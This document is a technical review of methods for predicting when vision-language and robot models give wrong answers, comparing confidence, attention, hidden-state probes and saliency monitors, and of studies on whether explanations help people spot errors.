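The best evidence about which figure to believe is another result from the Mann and colleagues study, an AUROC of 0.782 for self-consistency over ten samples on the same questions. When the answer is a single "Yes" or "No", these samples are drawn from the distribution that the confidence score describes. With the study's sampling settings, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 will answer "Yes" all ten times, and one that gives it 0.6 will do so about six times. Self-consistency is then a noisier version of the answer's probability and shouldn't predict errors much better. The same mismatch appears for PaliGemma and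 Qwen2-VL.

The low confidence figures therefore probably come from how the study measured confidence, for example by taking it at the wrong token. PaliGemma's probability was also a good predictor on other questions, with AUROCs of 0.892 on VQAv2 and 0.859 on TextVQA.

With only two possible answers, entropy and probability determine each other, so they should rank answers almost identically. In Wen and colleagues' table, their AUROCs nearly match on POPE, but for LLaVA on VOC they are 0.858 for entropy and 0.767 for probability. Because of this gap, the VOC figures for LLaVA deserve less weight.

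A reasonable working figure for confidence on POPE is about 0.8. Using it doesn't affect the finding that attention sharpness is no better than guessing, but it changes other comparisons. The network that Mann and colleagues trained on all of LLaVA's attention maps reached 0.725, which is well above 0.541 but below 0.8. Their hidden-state probe reached 0.956, so its lead shrinks from about 40 points to about 15.

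### Confidence without the picture

Another argument against relying on confidence is that it may measure how plausible an answer sounds rather than how well it fits the image. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LOOKBACK* using best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers and a score picks one. Their confidence score was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response.

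Cho and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to generate 25 responses for each of 1,000 VQAv2 questions and 1,000 COCO images, then scored the responses with and without the image. Self-certainty picked the same response both times in 36–64% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 4% by chance. This shows that much of the score has nothing to do with the picture. Cho and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as barely any change, because the choice did change in the other 36–64% of cases.

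They also replaced the image with a random one when scoring LLaVA's responses. On VQAv2, self-certainty lost about half of its advantage over choosing at random. On captions it lost none, so it was apparently selecting captions for something other than agreement with the image.

This seems to conflict with a result from Chen and colleagues. When they replaced the image with a blank one, entropy and probability detected hallucinated objects no better than chance, so both had depended heavily on the image. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues score only the object words, while self-certainty averages over every word, including "the" and "is". Cho and colleagues found that certainty was above average on such grammatical words and below average on nouns, adjectives and numbers, so the average can hide how confident the model is about the words that matter.

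Their method, LookBack, uses attention to correct for this. For each token $t$, it computes $A_t$, the share of attention on the image, averaged over all layers and heads. With $p_t$ as the token's probability, the score of a response is

$$S = \sum_t q_t\,\big(\log p_t + \alpha \log A_t\big) \qquad\qquad q_t = \frac{A_t^{\lambda}}{\sum_j A_j^{\lambda}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much attention to the image raises a token's score, and $\lambda$ sets how much more weight the average gives to tokens that attend to the image. If "a" places 0.1 of its attention on the image and "dog" places 0.3, then with $\lambda = 1$ "dog" gets three quarters of the weight. When both are zero, the score is just the average log-probability.

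Cho and colleagues tested LookBack on VQAv2, COCO captions, AMBER and HallusionBench, a benchmark where common expectations often conflict with the image. The table shows averages across these four datasets, with 5 and 25 responses per question.

| Average benchmark score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Self-certainty | 62.4 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
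| LookBack | 63.7 | 69.9 | 72.3 |

LookBack scored 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than self-certainty. Its largest gain was on VQAv2 with 25 responses from InternVL3, from 66.7% to 72.6%, but on HallusionBench it did no better than random choice for the same model. With 25 responses from LLaVA, LookBack reached about 64, far below the average of 90.3 that always picking the best response would give.

The random-image test is evidence against the idea that LookBack works only by selecting short responses. Short responses would tend to score higher because attention to the image falls as a response gets longer, and they leave less room for hallucinations. But changing the image doesn't change the length of a response, and it removed 90% of LookBack's advantage over random choice on captions and all of it on VQAv2. In 50 cases where LookBack and self-certainty had selected different captions for an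 image, annotators favoured LookBack's in 50% of their judgments and self-certainty's in 35%, and the rest were ties.

These results don't show how much attention adds to confidence, because LookBack uses both attention and the probability of the word the model chose, and self-certainty uses neither. Setting $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to zero in LookBack's formula would give a closer comparison. Cho and colleagues varied these settings for LLaVA on AMBER and found that raising either one helped, and that the attention term helped more when image-attending words also got more weight. So attention seems to be useful partly for identifying the words whose probabilities should count most. A filter that kept only nouns, adjectives and numbers might provide some of the same benefit without using the model's attention.

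LookBack also tends to miss errors about relations between objects, as these methods usually do. When LLaVA was asked whether some stuffed animals were bigger than a baby, LookBack selected a response in which the model attended strongly to both but got the comparison wrong.

### Adding the signals together

One direct way to test whether an explanation signal adds anything is to train the same kind of classifier twice, once on the model's confidence alone and once on confidence plus the signal, and compare the two on new images. Comparing a trained attention detector with raw entropy doesn't isolate the value of attention, because the detector has also learned from labelled errors. The baseline should also include every other predictor that is easy to compute, such as word position and repetition for captions. For yes-or-no questions, it should include the answer itself, since a model that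 answers "Yes" too readily will be wrong more often when it answers "Yes".

Researchers ran tests like this on text models before the current VLMs existed. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained a small classifier, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. The attributions came from LIME and SHAP, two methods that hide parts of the input and fit a simple model to the changes in output. For each property $v$, such as "proper noun in the question", the calibrator received the total attribution of the words with that property:

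$$F_v = \sum_{i \,:\, x_i \text{ has property } v} \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $x_i$. If the model ignored the proper nouns in a question, for instance, its answer might be about the wrong person.

The important control was a calibrator with the model's probabilities and the same word properties but no attributions. Ye and Durrett trained this calibrator and the one with attributions on 500 labelled examples and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The score in this table is the average quality of the answers a system keeps, over all levels of coverage.

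| Dataset | Probability only | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Attributions clearly helped, but the gain was large only on SQuAD-Adv. Each passage in that dataset ends with an extra sentence meant to draw the model to a wrong answer, so knowing which words the model used is unusually helpful. On the other two datasets, the attributions added one or two points and required many extra runs of the model for each question. A calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adv also did worse than plain probability on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. *CATfOOD* (2023) later extended the approach to explanations based on attention and gradients, which Ye and Durrett hadn't tested.

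For VLMs, the ablation of CADMP comes close to testing whether explanation signals add anything to the model's own confidence. On captions, Wen and colleagues raised the AUROC by 15 to 29 points when they added attention drift to the probability and masking features. However, neither version included the word's position as a feature, so some of the improvement may come from attention patterns that reveal it.

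On POPE, where position can't help, the gains almost disappear. The full detector differed from raw entropy by +0.3, +1.7 and −2.1 points in the three models. Attention or masking may add more on questions about relations, where confidence predicts errors poorly. For Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER's relation questions, entropy had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.731 for CADMP. Training alone probably doesn't explain this difference, because DHCP, which also learns from labelled answers, reached only 0.549.

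On captions, masking features improve error detection only slightly over the model's own confidence. For LLaVA, a word's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.715, and the detector with masking features reached 0.728. The gain was about 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL, but for InternVL-2.5 the detector with masking features did worse than probability alone.

Chen and colleagues did include a word's position, starting with a classifier that used only that and then adding groups of scores one after another. They trained on captions for 5,000 images and tested on captions for another 5,000. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where random scores would give 0.23.

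| Scores in the classifier | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + two scores comparing hidden states of words and image patches | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence (logit lens on the image patches) | 0.66 |
| + entropy and probability of the word | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues do not consider the first step a real gain. On their own, entropy and probability were the weakest scores in the study for this model, below SVAR and PAS, but adding them improved a classifier that already used all the other signals. A signal's AUROC on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a classifier. Because confidence was added last, the experiment shows that it adds to the internal signals but does not show whether they add to confidence.

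The HaloProbe ablation by Zohrabi and colleagues added head-level attention to a baseline that already included position, repetition and confidence, which is the right order for this question. The AUROC rose by about 11 points. This is the best evidence that attention contains information about errors that confidence lacks, but it comes from one older model and one task. There seems to be no comparable test of gradient maps or Shapley values in a current VLM.

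## Whether the predictors hold on new data, newer models and live systems

Researchers usually train a failure predictor on a VLM's answers to one set of questions and test it on other answers from the same set. A predictor can do well on that test by learning which objects that model tends to hallucinate in COCO photographs. Those patterns won't help when a blind person photographs a medicine bottle or an engineer replaces the model with a newer one.

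### New questions for the same model

Wen and colleagues trained two detectors on one dataset and tested them on another without adjustment. Their own detector, CADMP, uses attention drift and masking, while DHCP learns from the whole pattern of attention. The table compares these results with CADMP's AUROC when trained on the test dataset itself, and with the entropy of the model's output, which needs no training.

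| Model, training data → test data | DHCP, new dataset | CADMP, new dataset | CADMP, same dataset | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE → VOC | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.858 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VOC → POPE | 0.659 | 0.748 | 0.814 | 0.811 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, POPE → VOC | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.928 | 0.899 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, VOC → POPE | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE → VOC | 0.731 | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.909 |
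| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VOC → POPE | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.825 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE → AMBER objects | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE → AMBER attributes | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.808 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE → AMBER relations | 0.504 | 0.664 | 0.731 | 0.554 |

CADMP beat DHCP in all nine tests, but its AUROC was 4 to 14 points lower than when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. In seven of the nine, it did worse than plain entropy. The columns may not use exactly the same test questions, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but most of the gaps are larger. For questions about whether an object is present, a person with no labelled answers from the new dataset would usually do better using the model's own uncertainty than the attention detector.

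The dataset changes were also fairly mild, since COCO's 80 object categories include all 20 of VOC's. Screenshots or X-rays would be a much bigger change.

The result on relations is the most encouraging for attention. CADMP was trained only on questions about whether objects were present, yet its AUROC for errors about relations was 0.664, 11 points higher than entropy's. That is still too low for a useful alarm, but it suggests that some of what CADMP learned applies to more than one kind of error.

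DHCP's figures are less informative because Wen and colleagues trained it on far less data than its designers did. On LLaVA's POPE answers, DHCP even scored higher when trained on VOC (0.659) than when trained on POPE (0.607).

AUROC also doesn't show whether a cut-off chosen on old data still works on a new dataset. If every risk score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old cut-off flags far too many answers. Wen and colleagues report only AUROC for these tests. Zhang and colleagues applied their original DHCP detector to a new dataset and found that only about a third of its alarms were correct.

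### Fewer frames of video

Confidence can also stop predicting failure when conditions change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this by showing a model fewer video frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model from Google, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, with either 15 to 18 frames of each video or only six. It gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the system abstained whenever the score was below about 0.71.

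| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the cut-off | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| Coverage with the cut-off | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate among the answers given | 9.4% | 9.3% |

In Ortiz's tests, removing two thirds of the frames lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and average confidence by 3.2. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that it doesn't track the available evidence, but confidence should match the chance of being right, which fell by a similar amount. The confidence cut-off also worked, since the system answered fewer questions and kept its error rate at 9%. In Ortiz's main example, the model answers a question about two dogs correctly with a confidence of 1.00. With only six frames, it gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, which the cut-off would have blocked.

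Other results in the study support Ortiz better. In a separate run, the model replied with a single letter, and Ortiz used the probability of that letter as the confidence score. When the model saw six frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Error rates also differed by type of question. With six frames, the system still answered 81% of descriptive questions, such as what someone is holding, but its error rate on them rose from 7% to 14%. This is weak evidence because it compares only 6 wrong answers with 11, but it shows how the overall error rate can stay at 9% while the rate for one type of question rises.

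### Closed models, and errors other than invented objects

The providers of the strongest deployed VLMs don't give outsiders attention weights, gradients or hidden states, so no one outside Google could have run an attention detector on Gemini in that study. A provider could monitor these signals itself, but everyone else is limited to methods that need only the model's outputs.

The evidence about attention comes mostly from open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with 3 to 7 billion and say that larger or differently built ones may behave differently. This caution also applies to negative results, since attention sharpness might predict correctness in a closed model that only its developer can inspect.

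Hu and colleagues' early warning and Chen and colleagues' results for SVAR are some evidence that detection methods carry over to newer generations of small open models, but each new model needs a newly trained detector. The starting layer that Mann and colleagues recommend for hidden-state probes also differs by model: layer 31 for LLaVA-1.5, 15 for PaliGemma and 25 for Qwen2-VL.

Mann and colleagues also propose a rule for when to trust a probe on questions about whether an object is present. The operator tests the probe on a fresh set of labelled answers, then uses it if its AUROC is at least 0.90 and uses self-consistency if not. PaliGemma's probe fails this test even on POPE. On VQAv2 and TextVQA, where the questions are more varied, all three models' probes would fail it.

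Most of the attention detectors predict errors about objects in everyday photographs. A model reading a chart is more likely to take a value from the wrong bar than to invent an object, and one reading an X-ray may miss a faint shadow. Either error can occur without low attention to the image. Long reasoning could also make a heatmap for the final answer misleading, just as Welch and colleagues found that it makes the answer's probability an unreliable warning of error.

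### Saliency alarms in driving simulators

Engineers have tried explanation signals as live alarms in self-driving research. The networks they used take a camera image and output a steering angle, so they are not VLMs.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, used a gradient method called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to an image $x$ several times and averages the gradients of the network's output $f$:

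$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

During normal driving, the resulting map is bright along the edges of the lane. Before a car leaves the road, more of the brightness tends to fall on the background. ThirdEye reduces each map to one number, which can be the map's average brightness, its change since the last frame, or how badly a second network reconstructs it after training only on maps from normal driving. It also sets the alarm threshold from normal driving, so it needs no examples of failures.

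Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on more than 350 simulated failures caused by bad weather, poor light or deliberate damage to the driving network. It predicted up to 98% of them, up to three seconds ahead. That was 30% more than SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that only checks whether the camera images look unusual. The advantage was largest for damaged networks, which makes sense because the images still look normal in those cases.

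In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested two uncertainty methods in the same simulator, and these detected 6–15% more failures than ThirdEye and SelfOracle. Both methods get several steering angles for one image and raise an alarm if the angles disagree. One runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, and the other runs several separately trained networks. The separately trained networks caught most failures without any false alarms. Grewal and colleagues also warn that computing heatmaps while driving takes considerable extra time. Stocco worked on ThirdEye too, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to have made the comparison unfair. Using separately trained networks doesn't transfer directly to VLMs, however, because training several copies of a model with billions of parameters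 is rarely affordable.

### Monitors for robots

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are more closely related to VLMs, and many are built from them. They take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. A monitor for a VLA has to warn of a failure early enough for the robot to stop.

Some of these monitors don't use attention. The one in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network that computes a risk score from the VLA's last-layer hidden states. It is trained on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested on new ones. Over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, its simplest version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. A method that measures the distance between hidden states and stored examples of success and failure did about as well on familiar tasks (0.80) but fell to 0.67 on new ones. Scores based on the probabilities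 of the model's output tokens reached at most 0.62 on new tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also uses hidden states, along with the consistency of successive planned movements, and requires no examples of failure.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor from attention. Each time the robot chooses a movement, OGAM weights the attention on each image patch by its influence on that movement, then sums the results for each object in view. If the instruction is to put a bowl on a plate, it records four shares of this weighted attention: on the bowl and plate together, on the other object with the most, on all remaining objects, and on the gripper.

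OGAM then compares the sequence of these numbers with the sequence from one successful run of the same task. Some successful runs are slower than others, so it uses a method called dynamic time warping. Let $c(i,j)$ be the difference between moment $i$ of the new run and moment $j$ of the successful one. The lowest total mismatch up to those moments is

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

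The first two options let one run wait while the other moves on, so a run is penalized little for slowness alone. OGAM stops the robot if, for three straight seconds, the run strays from the successful pattern or falls short of completing it by clearly more than successful runs usually do.

Darwish and colleagues tested four VLAs in a simulated kitchen on ten tasks, each worded in 13 new ways. The table shows the share of failed runs that each monitor stopped. Each monitor also stopped 3–5% of the successful runs.

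| Failed runs stopped | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Attention to the named objects alone | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| The robot's movements, compared in the same way | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden-state probe | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Uncertainty about the movement | 15% | – | 60% | 91% |
| Number of failed runs | 67 | 15 | 25 | 11 |

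Measuring attention to the named objects worked much worse than comparing the whole sequence with one from a successful run. The third row suggests that much of OGAM's performance comes from the comparison itself, because using the robot's movements instead of attention worked nearly as well on three of the models. Attention caught about ten more failures than movements did on OpenVLA, one more on OpenVLA-OFT and one fewer on UniVLA. The hidden-state probe was also tested under harder conditions, because its training excluded the test task, while OGAM had a successful run of that task as a reference.

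This test changed only the wording and left every object in place. Darwish and colleagues also tried 87 new instructions, such as putting a familiar object somewhere new. OGAM rejected every run, but the robots failed to carry out any of these instructions, so a monitor that rejected everything would have done just as well. The failures OGAM missed on the original tasks are more informative. In most of them, the model attended to the right object but the gripper then missed it, much as a vision-language model can attend to a street sign and still misread it.

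Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, used attention to detect when a robot following directions has gone off course. They picked three of a model's 1,024 attention heads and tracked how widely they spread their attention over the instruction. On the routes used for tuning, this monitor caught 43.9% of the runs that went off course, with false alarms on 9.6% of the others. On routes in unfamiliar places, it caught 41.9% with the same rate of false alarms. A rule that raises the alarm when the robot stops moving caught 29.6%, with 5.9% false alarms.

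This monitor therefore holds up well on new data but misses more than half of the failures. It's also slow, because the signal has to stay above its threshold for nine steps in a row. On the real robot in Jeong and colleagues' demonstration, the model makes about one decision every three seconds, so an alarm takes about half a minute.

### When failures are rare

About half of OpenVLA's runs in the kitchen test failed, so nearly every alarm was real (58 of 61). A robot or VLM that people rely on should fail much less often, and most alarms could then be false even if the monitor were just as good.

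Suppose that a VLM gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers will catch 160 of the 200 errors. It will also flag 980 of the 9,800 right answers. That makes 1,140 alarms, of which only 14% are real. In general, if $r$ is the error rate, $d$ the share of errors caught and $f$ the share of right answers flagged, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

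The same monitor looks much better on a benchmark where the model gets 20% of the questions wrong, because 67% of its alarms are real. With a 2% error rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half of its alarms to be real. With OGAM's figures for OpenVLA, about 27% of alarms would be real.

The monitor still helps people who can do without the flagged answers. Of the 8,860 answers it lets through, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.45%. Whether that is worth 980 false alarms depends on what people must do after each alarm. Taking a second photograph is a small nuisance, but people who have to check every alarm by hand may start to ignore them. As models improve and errors become rarer, a larger share of the alarms from an equally accurate monitor will be false.

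### What each check costs

An attention score, a hidden-state probe and the answer's probability all use values from the run that produced the answer, so they add almost no computation. The detector in *SAFE*, for example, takes less than a millisecond. Attention is less convenient because fast software for running large models often avoids storing all the attention weights, and storing them can take too much memory, as Liu and colleagues found. Methods that use gradients, such as OGAM and ThirdEye, also need a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

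Masking roughly doubles the computation for a "Yes" or "No" answer because it needs a second run. CADMP chooses a separate region to hide for each object word, so a caption that names six objects needs six more runs. That is a lot of extra computation for the one or two points of AUROC that masking added on captions.

Self-consistency with ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, according to Mann and colleagues, though running the samples in parallel shortens the delay. In *SAFE*, generating ten candidate movements instead of one took 1.5 times as long with one VLA and 2.2 times as long with another. Such a delay may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a robot arm that is already moving.

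An operator could combine these methods by running a low-compute score on every answer and sampling only for the answers it flags. In the example with 10,000 answers, this takes about 11,400 extra samples instead of 100,000. If the second check also catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers, and the two checks make unrelated mistakes, 226 alarms remain and 57% of them are real. In practice that percentage would probably be lower, because an answer that looks doubtful under one method often looks doubtful under the other, so their mistakes will overlap. The second check also can't recover the 40 errors that the first one missed.

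## Whether people can use explanations to spot wrong answers

When a monitor flags an answer, someone often has to decide whether the answer is actually wrong. A heatmap might help that person even if it is useless as an automatic alarm, because a person can recognize that the bright region falls on a stuffed toy, while a program that measures the heatmap's sharpness cannot. Many researchers defend explanations in this way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024), for example, argues that making models explain their answers builds trust and exposes models that rely on biases and shortcuts.

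Some medical evidence suggests that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of clinicians. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses with explanations and four found no significant change. Some of the improvement may come from the AI's advice, though. In one study, clinicians' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmaps, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the advice. In 24 of the review's 33 assessments of trust, explanations made clinicians trust the AI more, which helps only when the AI is right.

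### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance is accepting answers that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting answers that are right. Researchers can measure both as rates:

$$O = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

The effect of an explanation is the difference in each rate between people who see it and people who see the same answers without it. Suppose a VLM gives 100 answers and 70 are right.

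| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 63% |
| Correct judgments | 74 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Seeing explanations didn't change people's overall accuracy, but it led them to accept seven more wrong answers. The explanations made people more likely to accept answers without improving their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

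The same change looks like an improvement if the model is more accurate. With 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, these rates would raise people's accuracy from 79% to 87%, but people would also accept about 32 of the wrong answers instead of 20. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore make an explanation seem helpful when it has made people worse at catching mistakes.

### Heatmaps for older models

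The first experiments on this question used systems that are now outdated. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers to predict whether a 2016 question-answering model would answer correctly. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. After each of the first 50 predictions, some workers learned whether the model had been right. The last 50 predictions were the test.

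Always guessing that the model was right gave 58% accuracy. Workers without feedback reached 63% and those with feedback about 76%. Adding an attention map, a Grad-CAM map or a bar chart of the model's confidence made no significant difference, with or without feedback. The study spread its workers over many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, people clearly learned more from 50 examples of the model's behaviour than from the heatmaps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also say that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

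Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs with that label. For everyday objects in their natural mix, people were right 84.8% of the time with confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap, the best result for heatmaps in these older studies.

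The gain didn't hold when errors were common. In a test set where two thirds of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 72.4% with confidence alone and 72.6% with Grad-CAM. People who saw Grad-CAM maps tended to accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right, so part of the earlier gain may have come from this, as in the example above. A heatmap from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier worked about as well (72.1%). On dog breeds, which few participants knew well, one type of heatmap lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. The similar photographs were the most useful aid for everyday objects (76.1%) but also lowered accuracy on dog breeds (57.2%).

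In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), 950 people took part in 19 small studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction about a bird photograph and its explanation, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Type of explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% |
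| ProtoPNet, matching patches from training photographs | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, matching patches in a decision tree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Treating each rejection as an alarm gives an AUROC of only 0.53 for people with Grad-CAM and 0.60 for people with ProtoPNet. These numbers don't show that the explanations caused the overreliance, because the study had no group without explanations. The study hid the species names, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hid some of the information prototype models use, which may have worsened the results in the last two rows.

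In one study, explanations rarely helped people find a model's bad habits, which is a different task from judging single answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to rely on planted cues, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who hadn't been told about possible cues couldn't detect the problem with any of the three kinds of explanation. Those who had been told were helped only by the kind that measures a model's reliance on concepts someone names in advance, and only when the cue was visible. Heatmaps didn't help either group. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and argues that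 some may reveal unknown cues.

### Heatmaps and text for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations from a medical VLM on 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

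Across all cases, accuracy was similar in the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw the heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The worst combination was wrong advice with a written explanation that was comparatively accurate about the X-ray, which participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with than wrong advice with no explanation. Yet participants rated written explanations the most useful and heatmaps the least, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between them.

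Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Their ratings were used to separate matched cases, where a good explanation came with right advice or a poor one with wrong advice, from mismatched cases. In the matched cases, heatmap and text together beat text alone by 7.1 points and the heatmap alone by 4.5. In the mismatched cases, participants did 4.9 points worse with a heatmap than with no explanation. Explanations therefore help people when those for right answers differ from those for wrong answers, which is also the condition for a signal to predict failure.

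Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because Saporta and colleagues had found it the most accurate of the common heatmap methods for medical images. But in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze less closely than a second radiologist's gaze did, scoring at most 0.44 for similarity compared with 0.63.

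### Written explanations

Most people now see a VLM's explanations as text. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether such text reveals an obvious defect. They selected questions that models answered correctly with colour images but incorrectly with greyscale copies. The 160 participants saw the colour images and didn't know that the models had been given greyscale ones. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw explanations.

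The explanations made the defective models look better. For wrong answers, average ratings of the models' competence rose from 1.6–1.9 to 1.9–2.2 out of 5. Ratings of their ability to recognize colours also rose, although their input contained no colour. One model had explained an answer by saying that the trees were green, presumably because trees usually are. The ratings stayed low because participants, unlike blind users, could see the picture and knew the answers were wrong.

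People notice some flaws in a VLM's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read one piece of reasoning, either sound or containing a planted error, about a moral situation shown in a picture. Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound cases. Missing steps, which participants noticed least often, were also the most common flaw when six VLMs wrote their own reasoning. Confident wording lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47% to 41%.

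Participants who missed a planted error trusted the model about as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.1 and 3.2 out of 7), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 2.0. No group saw only the verdict, so the study can't show whether seeing the reasoning helps or hurts overall.

Reading the reasoning closely can also mislead people about whether an answer is right. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that misread a diagram at the start and then reason consistently from the misreading, so someone without the diagram would find nothing wrong. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a model given misleading reasoning in its prompt repeated the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, then correctly answered "bottom right", so a careful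 reader would have rejected a right answer.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer 200 visual mathematics questions over several rounds, with all its earlier reasoning still in its context. The probability it assigned to its answers rose towards 100%, but its accuracy didn't improve.

### Scoring the explanation

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, found a way to make written explanations more useful, which was to check them and show people the result. Their first score, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second VLM confirms. The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. If $p_j$ is the probability that the explanation implies answer $j$, with the answers themselves blanked out,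 and answer 0 is the model's choice, then

$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}$$

In one example, LLaVA answers that a photograph of a clock on a building was taken at noon, when the right answer is afternoon. Its explanation mentions shadows that suggest a high sun. The second VLM confirms half of the explanation's claims, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with probability 0.98 and "afternoon" with probability 0.72, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57. The product of the two scores is 0.29.

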